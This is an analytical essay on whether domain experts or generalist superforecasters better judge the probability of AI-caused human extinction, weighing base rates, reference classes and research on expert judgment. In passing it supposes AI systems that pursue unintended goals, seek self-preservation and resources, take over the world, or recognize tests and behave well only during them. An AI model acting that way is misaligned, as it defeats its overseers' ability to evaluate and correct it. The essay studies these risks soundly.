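# Whether AI's novelty favors domain experts or generalist forecasters on extinction risk

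## The two groups, their estimates and the argument from novelty

No artificial intelligence (AI) system has ever caused anything like human extinction, so any probability for that event rests on judgment. Two groups have offered estimates. Domain experts have specialist knowledge of the subject, here AI or the dangers it may pose. Generalist forecasters predict events across many subjects, from elections to inflation, without specialist training in them, and those with the best records are called superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from both groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, reports that the median domain expert gave AI a 3% chance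 of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Karger points out that expected damage is calculated by multiplying a probability by the size of the harm, so choosing one group's probability over the other's changes the result in proportion.

One common reason for siding with the experts is that AI is new. If nothing like it has happened before, past events are a poor guide, and the people who understand the technology seem more likely to judge the risk correctly. Some critics argue that novelty leaves the experts as uninformed as everyone else, while others argue that it is a reason to prefer the generalists' caution.

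Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. The XPT counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results by the blogger Scott Alexander. Existential catastrophe is a wider category that also includes the permanent collapse of civilization and, in many people's usage, a permanent loss of human control over the future, so the two probabilities are not interchangeable. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 2023 study in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

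### How each group earned its standing

The word "superforecaster" comes from the research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run government-funded tournaments in which volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical and economic questions. The questions mostly resolved within two years, so the organizers could score the answers. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and the lowest average over many questions wins. Doing well requires calibration, meaning that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and a willingness to move away from 50% when the evidence allows.

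*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, summarizes research showing that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own area and that superforecasting skill in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another. Strong generalist forecasters also disagree about AI risk. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion of the XPT results, one contributor pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, whose members had given much higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters.

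Domain experts are considered experts because they know the subject. For the XPT, two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* described the resulting groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Publications and job titles are evidence of knowledge, but they don't show whether a person's past predictions came true.

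"AI expert" also covers two kinds of specialist. Machine-learning researchers design and train AI systems and study how they perform. AI-risk specialists study how advanced systems might cause large-scale harm, for instance by pursuing goals their designers never intended, and what developers or governments could do about it. Some people do both, but knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on how a government would respond to a dangerous one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of machine-learning researchers, describes its respondents as experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting in general, but still counts them among the people best placed to make educated guesses. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. This may be because thinking about the risk reveals the danger, or because worried people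 think about it more. In either case, the median "expert" estimate depends on how many of each kind of specialist are surveyed.

The XPT's experts were a mixed group. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and met only some of the 169 participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he dealt with (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). The organizers of the 2023 adversarial collaboration chose its "concerned" experts more deliberately, through referrals from staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and from members of the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. These experts needed high estimates to join that side of the debate, so their estimates can't be taken as the average opinion of people who build AI.

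### Base rates, and two ways to forecast

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives an example from car insurance that helps explain the argument from novelty. An insurer cannot know whether a new customer will crash next year, but it has records of other drivers in the same city. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases on which the insurer bases its estimate. If 50 in every 1,000 of them had an accident last year, the base rate is 5%. Narrowing the class to drivers of the same age, or with the same type of car, will change the figure. The essay suggests that different choices of data might change it by about a fifth, which an insurer can tolerate.

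Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view. The customer's sister takes the inside view, forecasting from the details and causes of the case at hand, such as his new night work and his worn brakes. A good forecaster uses both, and superforecasters have a reputation for starting with the outside view. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) prompts a language model to imitate a superforecaster, with instructions to begin by looking for classes of similar events and to base its first estimate on how often such events occur.

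The insurer's method is hard to apply to extinction caused by AI, because there are no records of comparable planets. Forecasters can still use the sister's method, which means working out how capable AI systems might become, what they might aim at and what people would do to stop them.

### The argument in steps

The simplest way to choose between the groups is to trust the one with the better forecasting record. One contributor to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* did this, arguing that domain experts predict badly and superforecasters predict much better, so everyone should revise their views on AI risk. The argument from novelty is a reason not to apply that record to AI risk.

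1. Generalists' accuracy depends on base rates.
2. AI has no adequate reference class, and so no usable base rate for extinction.
3. Domain experts' knowledge, which concerns how AI works and how it could do harm, does not depend on precedents.
4. Domain experts' estimates of extinction from AI are therefore more likely to be right than generalists'.

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a conditional version of the argument. He said superforecasters have shown their accuracy in regular times, but someone who thinks AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it may want to defer to those people. He did not endorse that condition, but a contributor to another online discussion of the XPT did, for three reasons. The first was that most people grow up with geopolitics in the news and have passable models of it, but not of AI. The second was that geopolitical events have fairly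 clear reference classes and AI does not, so the outside view is less useful for AI. The third was that AI is technically complex enough for study to improve forecasts, especially since the systems in question do not exist yet.

Steps 1 and 2 are sensible reasons to trust the generalists less, but only step 3, the claim that experts can do without precedents, is a reason to trust the experts more. If that claim is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, however unprecedented AI may be.

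### If novelty undercuts both groups

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the fullest case that forecasting fails on a question as novel as AI extinction. It argues that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic in three ways: with past cases, with a theory from which the probability follows, or with a personal record of good judgment. AI extinction has no past cases, and although the essay accepts that uniqueness is a matter of degree, it finds AI extinction far less like anything on record than even the collapse of the Soviet Union was. A theory can make up for missing cases, as with asteroids, where physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of enormous ones. AI specialists have no comparable model of technological progress or political response. A personal record would not be enough either, just as a fine history of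 predicting elections would not help a forecaster convince anyone that aliens were about to land. The essay objects to using these numbers in public policy, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

The asteroid example supports the critics of step 3. It shows that people can understand a risk without a direct precedent, since nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilization. AI specialists would still have to show that they have this kind of knowledge about AI.

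People who run forecasting tournaments concede much of this. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) called such tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the XPT, acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. But Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris against assuming that the truth lies between 0.38% and 3%, since both groups' estimates could be too high or too low.

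Others doubt that the generalists have lost as much as step 1 implies. In one forum exchange about the gap, a commenter argued that choosing a reference class for extinction is so difficult that people fall back on intuition. Another replied that superforecasters have a record of finding good methods for hard questions, and that AI extinction is probably not the only tricky one they have met. Tetlock has made a related point about Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which looked unique. A forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, all of which have precedents. The reply is a good answer to the idea that generalists merely look up frequencies, but it does not show that their skill extends from questions about currency unions to questions about human extinction.

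### If novelty favors the generalists

The remaining position treats AI's novelty as a reason to doubt predictions of enormous effects, since new technologies have often prompted such predictions and many came to little. McCluskey reports that skeptics in the XPT remembered technologies, including the internet, that had done less for economic growth than forecast, and presumed that whoever predicts the biggest effects tends to be wrong. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, leaned the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute describes them as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and as doubting that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting.

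This is still an outside view, with a different reference class. Even if AI itself has no precedents, a generalist can look at past arguments that something new would transform or destroy the world and check how they turned out. The reliability of the answer depends on which arguments are included, and that choice is as open to dispute as the choice of any other reference class. McCluskey, who was more worried than most of his fellow superforecasters, agreed that AI had looked overhyped for 75 years and that industries seldom switch from overstating their progress to understating it, but he thought the AI industry had made that switch.

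The concerned experts also relied on a precedent. They started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. Both groups therefore reasoned from precedents, which is a problem for step 3 whichever precedent is better.

Matt Clancy prefers the generalists without appealing to novelty. His paper, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), concerns biological risks. His reasons include signs of a pessimism bias among people with high estimates, and what he calls "scant" evidence on the two groups' track records.

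### Which evidence bears on which step

The extinction forecasts themselves cannot show which group is more accurate. If humanity survives to 2100, the result will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03, since they gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity is extinct, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. Other evidence is needed, and a different kind is relevant to each step of the argument.

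Forecasting contests on other subjects test whether generalists' accuracy depends on base rates (step 1). If their lead over specialists shrinks on questions with little historical data, that supports the step. If it doesn't shrink, they must be doing more than applying base rates.

We can examine whether AI lacks an adequate reference class (step 2) partly through theory and partly by trying to build one. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls superhuman artificial general intelligence "in a real sense unprecedented" but still collects reference classes for it. In the XPT, the two groups gave virtually identical forecasts of about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which data go back millions of years. Astral Codex Ten observed that, across the tournament, the groups agreed where there was clear past data and disagreed about things that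 had never happened. That pattern fits the idea that AI lacks a usable base rate, but it does not favor either group, because all three positions give reason to expect disagreement where data are lacking.

Research on how specialists acquire good judgment, and whether they need repeated practice with prompt feedback, bears on the claim that experts don't depend on precedents (step 3). The content of the forecast matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute traced the disagreement over AI risk partly to different views on how soon AI will far surpass humans and how often it will develop dangerous goals, which are questions for AI specialists. But it also found that the two sides disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond to the danger, and knowledge of machine learning helps little with either question.

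The comparative conclusion (step 4) needs a direct test, and the closest one available is how accurately each group forecast progress in AI, a fast-changing technology, on questions that have since resolved. Karger still expected the results to be unclear, because XPT participants who disagreed sharply about extinction had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts, so accuracy about the next two years of AI might be weak evidence of who is right about the next eighty.

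## Theory: base rates for an event that has never happened

The second step of the argument from novelty is that AI has no adequate reference class, and so no usable base rate for extinction. Some people who say this mean that nothing in the past resembles AI. Others mean that AI resembles many things in the past and nobody can say which should count. Forecasters can use some simple mathematics to get around a shortage of cases, but it doesn't help them choose among too many classes.

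### The reference class problem

Like the insurance customer's possible crash, every event belongs to many classes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects most other accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to say which facts about the customer the belief should respond to, and different facts lead to different numbers. Allowing any internally consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but Hájek replies that such probabilities give nobody a reason to act on them. He concludes that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so the customer has one chance of an accident given that he lives in this city and another given that he works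 nights.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for any individual case. Human extinction is an individual case, so on this argument the tools cannot solve the problem for those forecasting it.

An event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero. Dividing the number of past occurrences by the number of opportunities would always give zero for such an event, but this rule is unreliable when there are few observations. In a 2021 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson illustrates the problem with someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen three times. The rule would make that person certain of a fourth sunrise, which three observations don't justify.

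### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better answer to the sunrise question. Suppose that every year carries the same unknown chance, p, of some event, and that before any evidence comes in, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a known p, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging that over all the possible values of p gives

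∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same step, the chance of n + N years without the event is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next N years will be free of the event, given that the first n were: (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). The chance of at least one occurrence in the next N years is whatever remains:

N/(n + N + 1).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is 1/5 after three sunrises and about one in a million after a million sunrises.

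To apply the rule to extinction, a forecaster has to decide when to start counting. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 70 years of AI research without an extinction. For the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the rule then gives a 74/145, or 51%, chance of extinction. But humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, and starting the count there gives 74/300,075, or about 0.025%.

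Neither figure is credible. The first problem with 51% is Laplace's starting assumption. With n at 0 and N at 1 the rule gives 1/2, so anyone applying it in 1956 would have had to give even odds that AI research would kill everybody within a year. Davidson considers this the main problem with using the rule to predict when advanced AI will arrive, and it is surely worse for predicting extinction. Most of the 70 trials were also irrelevant. A checkers program could not have exterminated humanity, so surviving it is no evidence about systems that might be able to.

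Dropping the irrelevant years doesn't help. If only the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 count, n falls to 4 and the probability of extinction by 2100 rises to 94%. With so few trials, the result mostly reflects the rule's extreme starting assumption.

The 0.025% figure rests on many trials, but none of them involved dangerous AI. Humanity's survival for 300,000 years is evidence that asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases rarely wipe out humans. Even that evidence is weaker than it seems because of a selection effect, since anyone able to count the years will find an unbroken record of survival, whether the species was safe or lucky. Freitas-Groff raises this caveat about natural risks, though he thinks it matters less for recent human-made dangers.

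Other species provide a partial check, since humans can observe their extinctions. Freitas-Groff collects yearly extinction rates from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which estimates them from the lifespans of species. The rate is about 0.6 in a million for *Homo erectus* and about 5 in a million for Neanderthals, which gives a risk of between 0.004% and 0.04% over 74 years. Laplace's figure of 0.025% falls inside that range, so it may be a fair estimate for a world without AI.

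The two results differ by a factor of about 2,000, although they come from the same formula and the same observation that humans are still here. Nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of starting date. The unit of time hardly matters, since counting months of AI research instead of years only raises the answer from 51.0% to 51.4%. By comparison, the experts' and superforecasters' medians in the XPT differ by a factor of eight.

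The 0.025% and 51% figures each contain an identifiable mistake, so the spread between them isn't a reason to treat every number in that range as equally reasonable. A forecaster who knows about both mistakes has less to be uncertain about than the spread suggests.

### The classes people propose

Freitas-Groff gathered many reference classes, or sets of events to which the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might belong. Superhuman AGI means AI that outperforms people across the full range of mental tasks. For each class, he measured how often extinction, or the nearest available equivalent, had occurred. He converted the results into risks over ten years, over fifty years and per event, then averaged them. He weighted classes equally by default, but gave less weight to near-duplicates and more to comparisons he found especially convincing.

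**Earlier technologies.** Skeptics in the XPT had this reference class in mind when they compared AI with the internet. Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause something like extinction. None did. He used a variant of Laplace's rule that starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival, which makes the estimate 1/(2 + 2n) after n harmless inventions. The estimate is 5% if the inventions are sorted into nine broad categories and 0.6% if about 80 of them are counted separately. How finely one divides the same history therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about eight, as large as the gap between the two groups in the XPT.

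Nine harmless categories also provide very little evidence. If each had carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the 5% and similar estimates as something like upper bounds, because they leave out everything else people know about human survival.

He also estimated that 18% of the inventions that could have looked transformative did transform the world, on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution. So the skeptics have a point that big predictions about new technology usually fail, but a success rate of nearly one in five is much too high to justify dismissing such predictions. The figure also can't be used as a probability of extinction, because an invention can transform the world without killing anyone.

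People have often predicted the end of the world, and it has not happened. *On AI Doom*, a post on a personal blog, grants that this would be a good reason to discount present fears if every generation had expected Armageddon and had arguments about as good as today's. That condition is hard to meet. The failure of a prophecy taken from scripture, for example, is little evidence against a warning from engineers about their own product.

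The selection effect is strongest for predictions of human extinction. Any list of past ones will show a 100% failure rate, however good the predictors were, because nobody would have survived a correct one to write the list. Predictions of smaller disasters would make a fairer test, since people survive those and can record both correct and incorrect predictions. The record of failed extinction predictions still weakens the case of anyone whose only evidence is that many people are worried.

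The concerned side in the 2023 adversarial collaboration relied on comparing AI to a more capable species displacing others, and Freitas-Groff gives this comparison more weight than any other. About half of the world's megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) went extinct after humans arrived, as did 67% of megafauna genera, which are groups of related species.

Those figures describe what one very unusual species did. Freitas-Groff points out that other great apes are also intelligent and, as far as he knows, have not exterminated any species. If the reference class is the arrival of each of the eight great ape species, the average falls from 50% to about 6%. If it is the arrival of each of the roughly 450 primate species, the average falls to 0.1%. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who remarks that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled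 their fate. Invasive mammals, which bring new abilities into an ecosystem without necessarily being clever, also give low numbers. Each predator introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores did not raise it.

The base rate also depends on which victims humans are compared to. A reader of the essay suggested to Freitas-Groff that humans facing AI would be more like the other human species that met *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths, since they would compete with AI for more of the same resources. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that perhaps one of the roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, the Neanderthals, had died out because of modern humans. He also found research attributing most of the extinctions to climate change. One in 18 is about 6%, close to his average for species in general, but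 he judged the evidence too unclear to use. Unlike all of these victims, humans also have some say over how the newcomer is designed.

A forecaster can instead start with how hard it is to kill everyone. Freitas-Groff collected estimates of extinction risk from asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks and other dangers, which averaged about 0.005% over fifty years. He expects this to be too low for AI because a system with its own goals, unlike an asteroid, might seek out survivors. But the argument about AI has much less empirical support.

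The fifty-year estimates for three of these classes, with one he trusted less, are as follows.

| Reference class in Freitas-Groff's essay | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Known threats of extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The two columns average the same sort of evidence differently. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are, so one large estimate can dominate it. A geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes a root, so small estimates can pull it down. For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 1%. Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean is 3.75% and his geometric mean is 0.03%, so the choice of average alone changes the answer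 by a factor of more than 100.

He concludes that the probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 is anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. He calls the work rough and says it unavoidably relies on intuition. His range for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control is much higher, at 5% to 60%. That control wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic, since people might still decide what the AI does with the resources, but it means that a low estimate for extinction doesn't imply a small effect on the world.

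Freitas-Groff concluded that past AI incidents, which might seem the best reference class, were uninformative about extinction. He fitted statistical distributions to the deaths in a database of these incidents and extrapolated to eight billion deaths. None of the distributions passed a test of fit, and the database held a few dozen deadly incidents at most.

Historical comparisons can also be used to answer people who say that a danger is pure fantasy. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence could go wrong with things that have already happened. But a collection of things that went wrong can't provide a base rate, because it leaves out the times they didn't go wrong.

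### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson studied a different first-time event, the arrival of AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He kept Laplace's basic idea but corrected the assumption that made its results absurd.

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not yet arrived. Each year of effort counts as a trial that could have produced AGI. After 64 failed years, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson thought this was too high because the rule assigns a 50% chance to the first trial. He replaced that 50% with an estimate from looser reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He put the chance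 that such a technology arrives in its first year of development between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The result is a "semi-informative prior", a starting probability based on general knowledge about technology but not on the details of how anyone might build AGI.

If the first-trial probability is 1/X, then in his preferred version the chance of success in the next N years, after n failures, is

N/(n + N + X − 1).

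Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and raising it to 300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. If each fixed percentage increase in computing power counts as a trial, rather than each year, the same period contains many more trials and Davidson's central estimate rises to 15%. After combining several versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036, with plausible alternatives between 1% and 18%. He deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers seemed to be to AGI, and offered these numbers as a starting point.

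A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model by the research group Epoch AI, called the method useless because it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection, and argued that the trials are a convenience and that one can read the model as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. That seems a fair defense of the formula, but it doesn't answer the commenter's stronger complaint, that the first-trial probability has little basis. Davidson himself says that this probability affects the result more than any other input and is the hardest to determine.

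This weakness is more serious for extinction. Davidson could draw on decades of failed attempts to build AGI, but there have been almost no years in which AI could have killed everyone. If the count of trials begins in 2027, his formula turns a first-year probability of 1 in 19,400 into the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, and one of 1 in 2,400 into the experts' 3%. Justifying one of those starting probabilities over the other would settle the disagreement without the formula.

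### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether any of this applies to AI. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson reasoned from the few earlier transitions of comparable size. Farming and industry had each greatly accelerated economic growth, and he thought AI might be the next such transition. In his account, the gains from those transitions had spread widely and no small group had used them to take over the world, so he doubted that one AI project would.

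Hanson argued that forecasters should trust theories built on concepts that have already proved useful in many familiar cases. It is easy to invent abstract concepts for a future technology and reason from them to a dramatic conclusion. If a theory of runaway self-improvement applies only to something nobody has seen, it has never been tested.

Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. Students can estimate when they will finish a thesis by asking how late other students were, because the same sorts of delay will affect them. But human brains barely changed between the invention of farming and the rise of industry, he argued, so we can't infer from those two cases what happens when the inventing minds can themselves be redesigned. He later complained, in an essay that Freitas-Groff discusses, that people were using the phrase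 "outside view" to end conversations by announcing a reference class and treating every reason for doubting it as an excuse.

Freitas-Groff answers that a reference class should start the conversation. Another objection is that such arguments become "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering its favorite comparison. He replies that some comparisons are still better than others, and that laying them out shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

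Yudkowsky seems right that the evidence for the outside view comes from problems with many similar cases. Freitas-Groff cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that the outside view was much more likely to be realistic than an inside view of equal skill, but three or four economic revolutions are not many cases. Hanson's point still holds, because Yudkowsky's own argument draws on general claims about intelligence, such as the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources. As Freitas-Groff notes, that should be true of intelligent animals as well as AI, so the history of other species can be evidence for or against it. Forecasters can also take an outside view by extending trends in AI's own progress, and they can soon check those forecasts.

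### How much novelty takes away

Some critics think AI differs too much from everything before it for any of these comparisons to work. One of them told Freitas-Groff that the reasons for doubt he had listed were "overpowering", since a superintelligent AI could threaten all carbon-based life by, for instance, removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. If they are right, base rates are worthless here and step 2 is true. But the objection assumes a system with both the power and the motive to do such a thing, and the original question was how likely such a system is.

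Forecasters adjust base rates even on familiar subjects. Astral Codex Ten discusses an XPT question on natural pandemics, for which centuries of records suggest a chance of about 20% by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, both far below the historical rate, presumably because medicine has improved. Their estimates differed by a factor of two, compared with a factor of eight on extinction from AI. Because AI is new, they had less history to start from and more adjusting to do, but this differs only in degree from what they did for pandemics.

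The remaining classes make some estimates harder to defend than others. A forecaster who puts the risk well below 1 in 10,000 has to treat AI much like an asteroid or a supernova, as a danger with no aims. An estimate above one half requires relying on what humans did to the megafauna and ignoring every other intelligent species. Freitas-Groff reports that most of his classes don't support a probability that high. People may have arguments strong enough to justify either extreme, but their estimates would then rest mostly on those arguments rather than on the base rates.

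Base rates can't settle the dispute when both estimates fall between the extremes. Both XPT medians, 0.38% and 3%, lie between Freitas-Groff's two averages of 0.03% and 3.75%. The comparison is loose, because his figures concern the first decades of superhuman AI, while the XPT medians are for extinction by 2100, whether or not such AI arrives. Even so, the historical comparisons rule out neither group's median. Step 2 is right that AI has no single adequate base rate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the past places no limits on a sensible estimate.

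Freitas-Groff treats his results as priors, and his own final probabilities are higher. He recommends adjusting a prior by multiplying its odds by how many times as likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true as if it were false. Going from 0.38% to 3% takes evidence that would be about eight times as likely if the claim were true. A specialist's alarm could be evidence that strong, but only if specialists would be far less likely to be alarmed about an AI that was not going to kill anyone.

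## Research on expertise: when specialists can judge something new

The third step of the argument from novelty assumes that knowing how AI works lets specialists tell a dangerous technology from a harmless one without precedents. Psychologists have studied for decades which professionals' judgment can be trusted, and most of their findings count against this assumption. But they mainly studied intuition, and AI specialists can answer that they rely on theory instead.

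### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite opinions of experts and expected to disagree, but they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their minds and acted on it, with good results. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each candidate would do, even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

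"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats intuition as recognition. An expert notices a cue and remembers what has gone with it before. This can work only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

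Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders don't meet the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, its price would already have risen, so experience can't teach a trader to predict the rise.

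An environment can be valid and still uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they improve because some bets are better than others and they play often enough to learn which.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often depends more on how well the pieces of a story fit together than on how good the pieces are. A detailed account of how AI would kill everyone, or of why it never could, may therefore seem more reliable than it is.

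Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, compared professions and found good judgment among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor judgment among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. He argued that earlier researchers had reached contradictory conclusions about experts because they studied different fields. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behavior, while those who studied thinking had looked at experts on subjects that don't change, such as physics.

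Shanteau associated good judgment with tasks that recur often, concern things more than behavior, provide feedback and can be broken into parts. He associated poor judgment with unique problems, changing conditions and subjects where experts disagree about what they are observing. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

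Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, the one for good expert judgment and the one for poor, because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm, so it is more useful to ask which forecasts AI specialists have had a chance to learn to make than whether they are experts.

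### Applying the conditions to AI

Forecasting the next AI model's abilities comes closest to meeting the conditions. Researchers know how much computing power and data went into earlier models and how performance changed as developers added more. New models appear every few months, so a forecaster soon learns whether a prediction was right. The median respondent to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* had worked in their area for five years, long enough to have seen many releases.

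Even here, the cues are stable only while training methods stay roughly the same, and a new method can break an old trend. Researchers also get most of their feedback on building models, so those who never write down a forecast get little practice at forecasting.

Researchers don't get this feedback when they forecast decades ahead. The same survey asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of this happening, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined date moved from 2047 to 2116, though an occupation seems to be little more than a bundle of tasks. Different people answered the different versions, so these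 gaps don't show that any individual was inconsistent. But a group that had learned to judge how far away such machines were should not be so sensitive to wording.

One widely cited finding about these long-range forecasts is wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this result to a spreadsheet error and reports that Armstrong and Sotala agree. Their public data did not divide the predictors into experts and non-experts. The error does not affect their theoretical reasons for expecting poor predictions, which draw on Shanteau's comparison, but the paper does not show that AI experts do no better than amateurs.

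The behavior of much more advanced AI systems is harder to forecast than their abilities. Specialists can observe today's models as often as they like, and some of what they learn will carry over to those systems. But their position resembles that of the experienced firefighters Kahneman and Klein describe, who enter a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. The firefighters know a great deal about fires but have had no opportunity to learn how this building will fail.

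Experience can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked" for environments that teach people the wrong lesson, and Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. AI developers could face a wicked environment if a system learned to recognize tests and behave well only during them. They would see fewer problems over time while the danger stayed the same or grew. Researchers who spend their days constructing situations in which models misbehave could make the opposite mistake and overestimate how common misbehavior is.

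Klein's work also partly supports the specialists. He regards noticing that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, as when a physician senses that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. Specialists who insist that AI systems are unlike earlier software may be exercising that skill. But a physician who recognizes an unfamiliar disease doesn't necessarily know whether it is fatal. Similarly, recognizing that AI is unfamiliar would justify more uncertainty about it, but not any particular probability of extinction.

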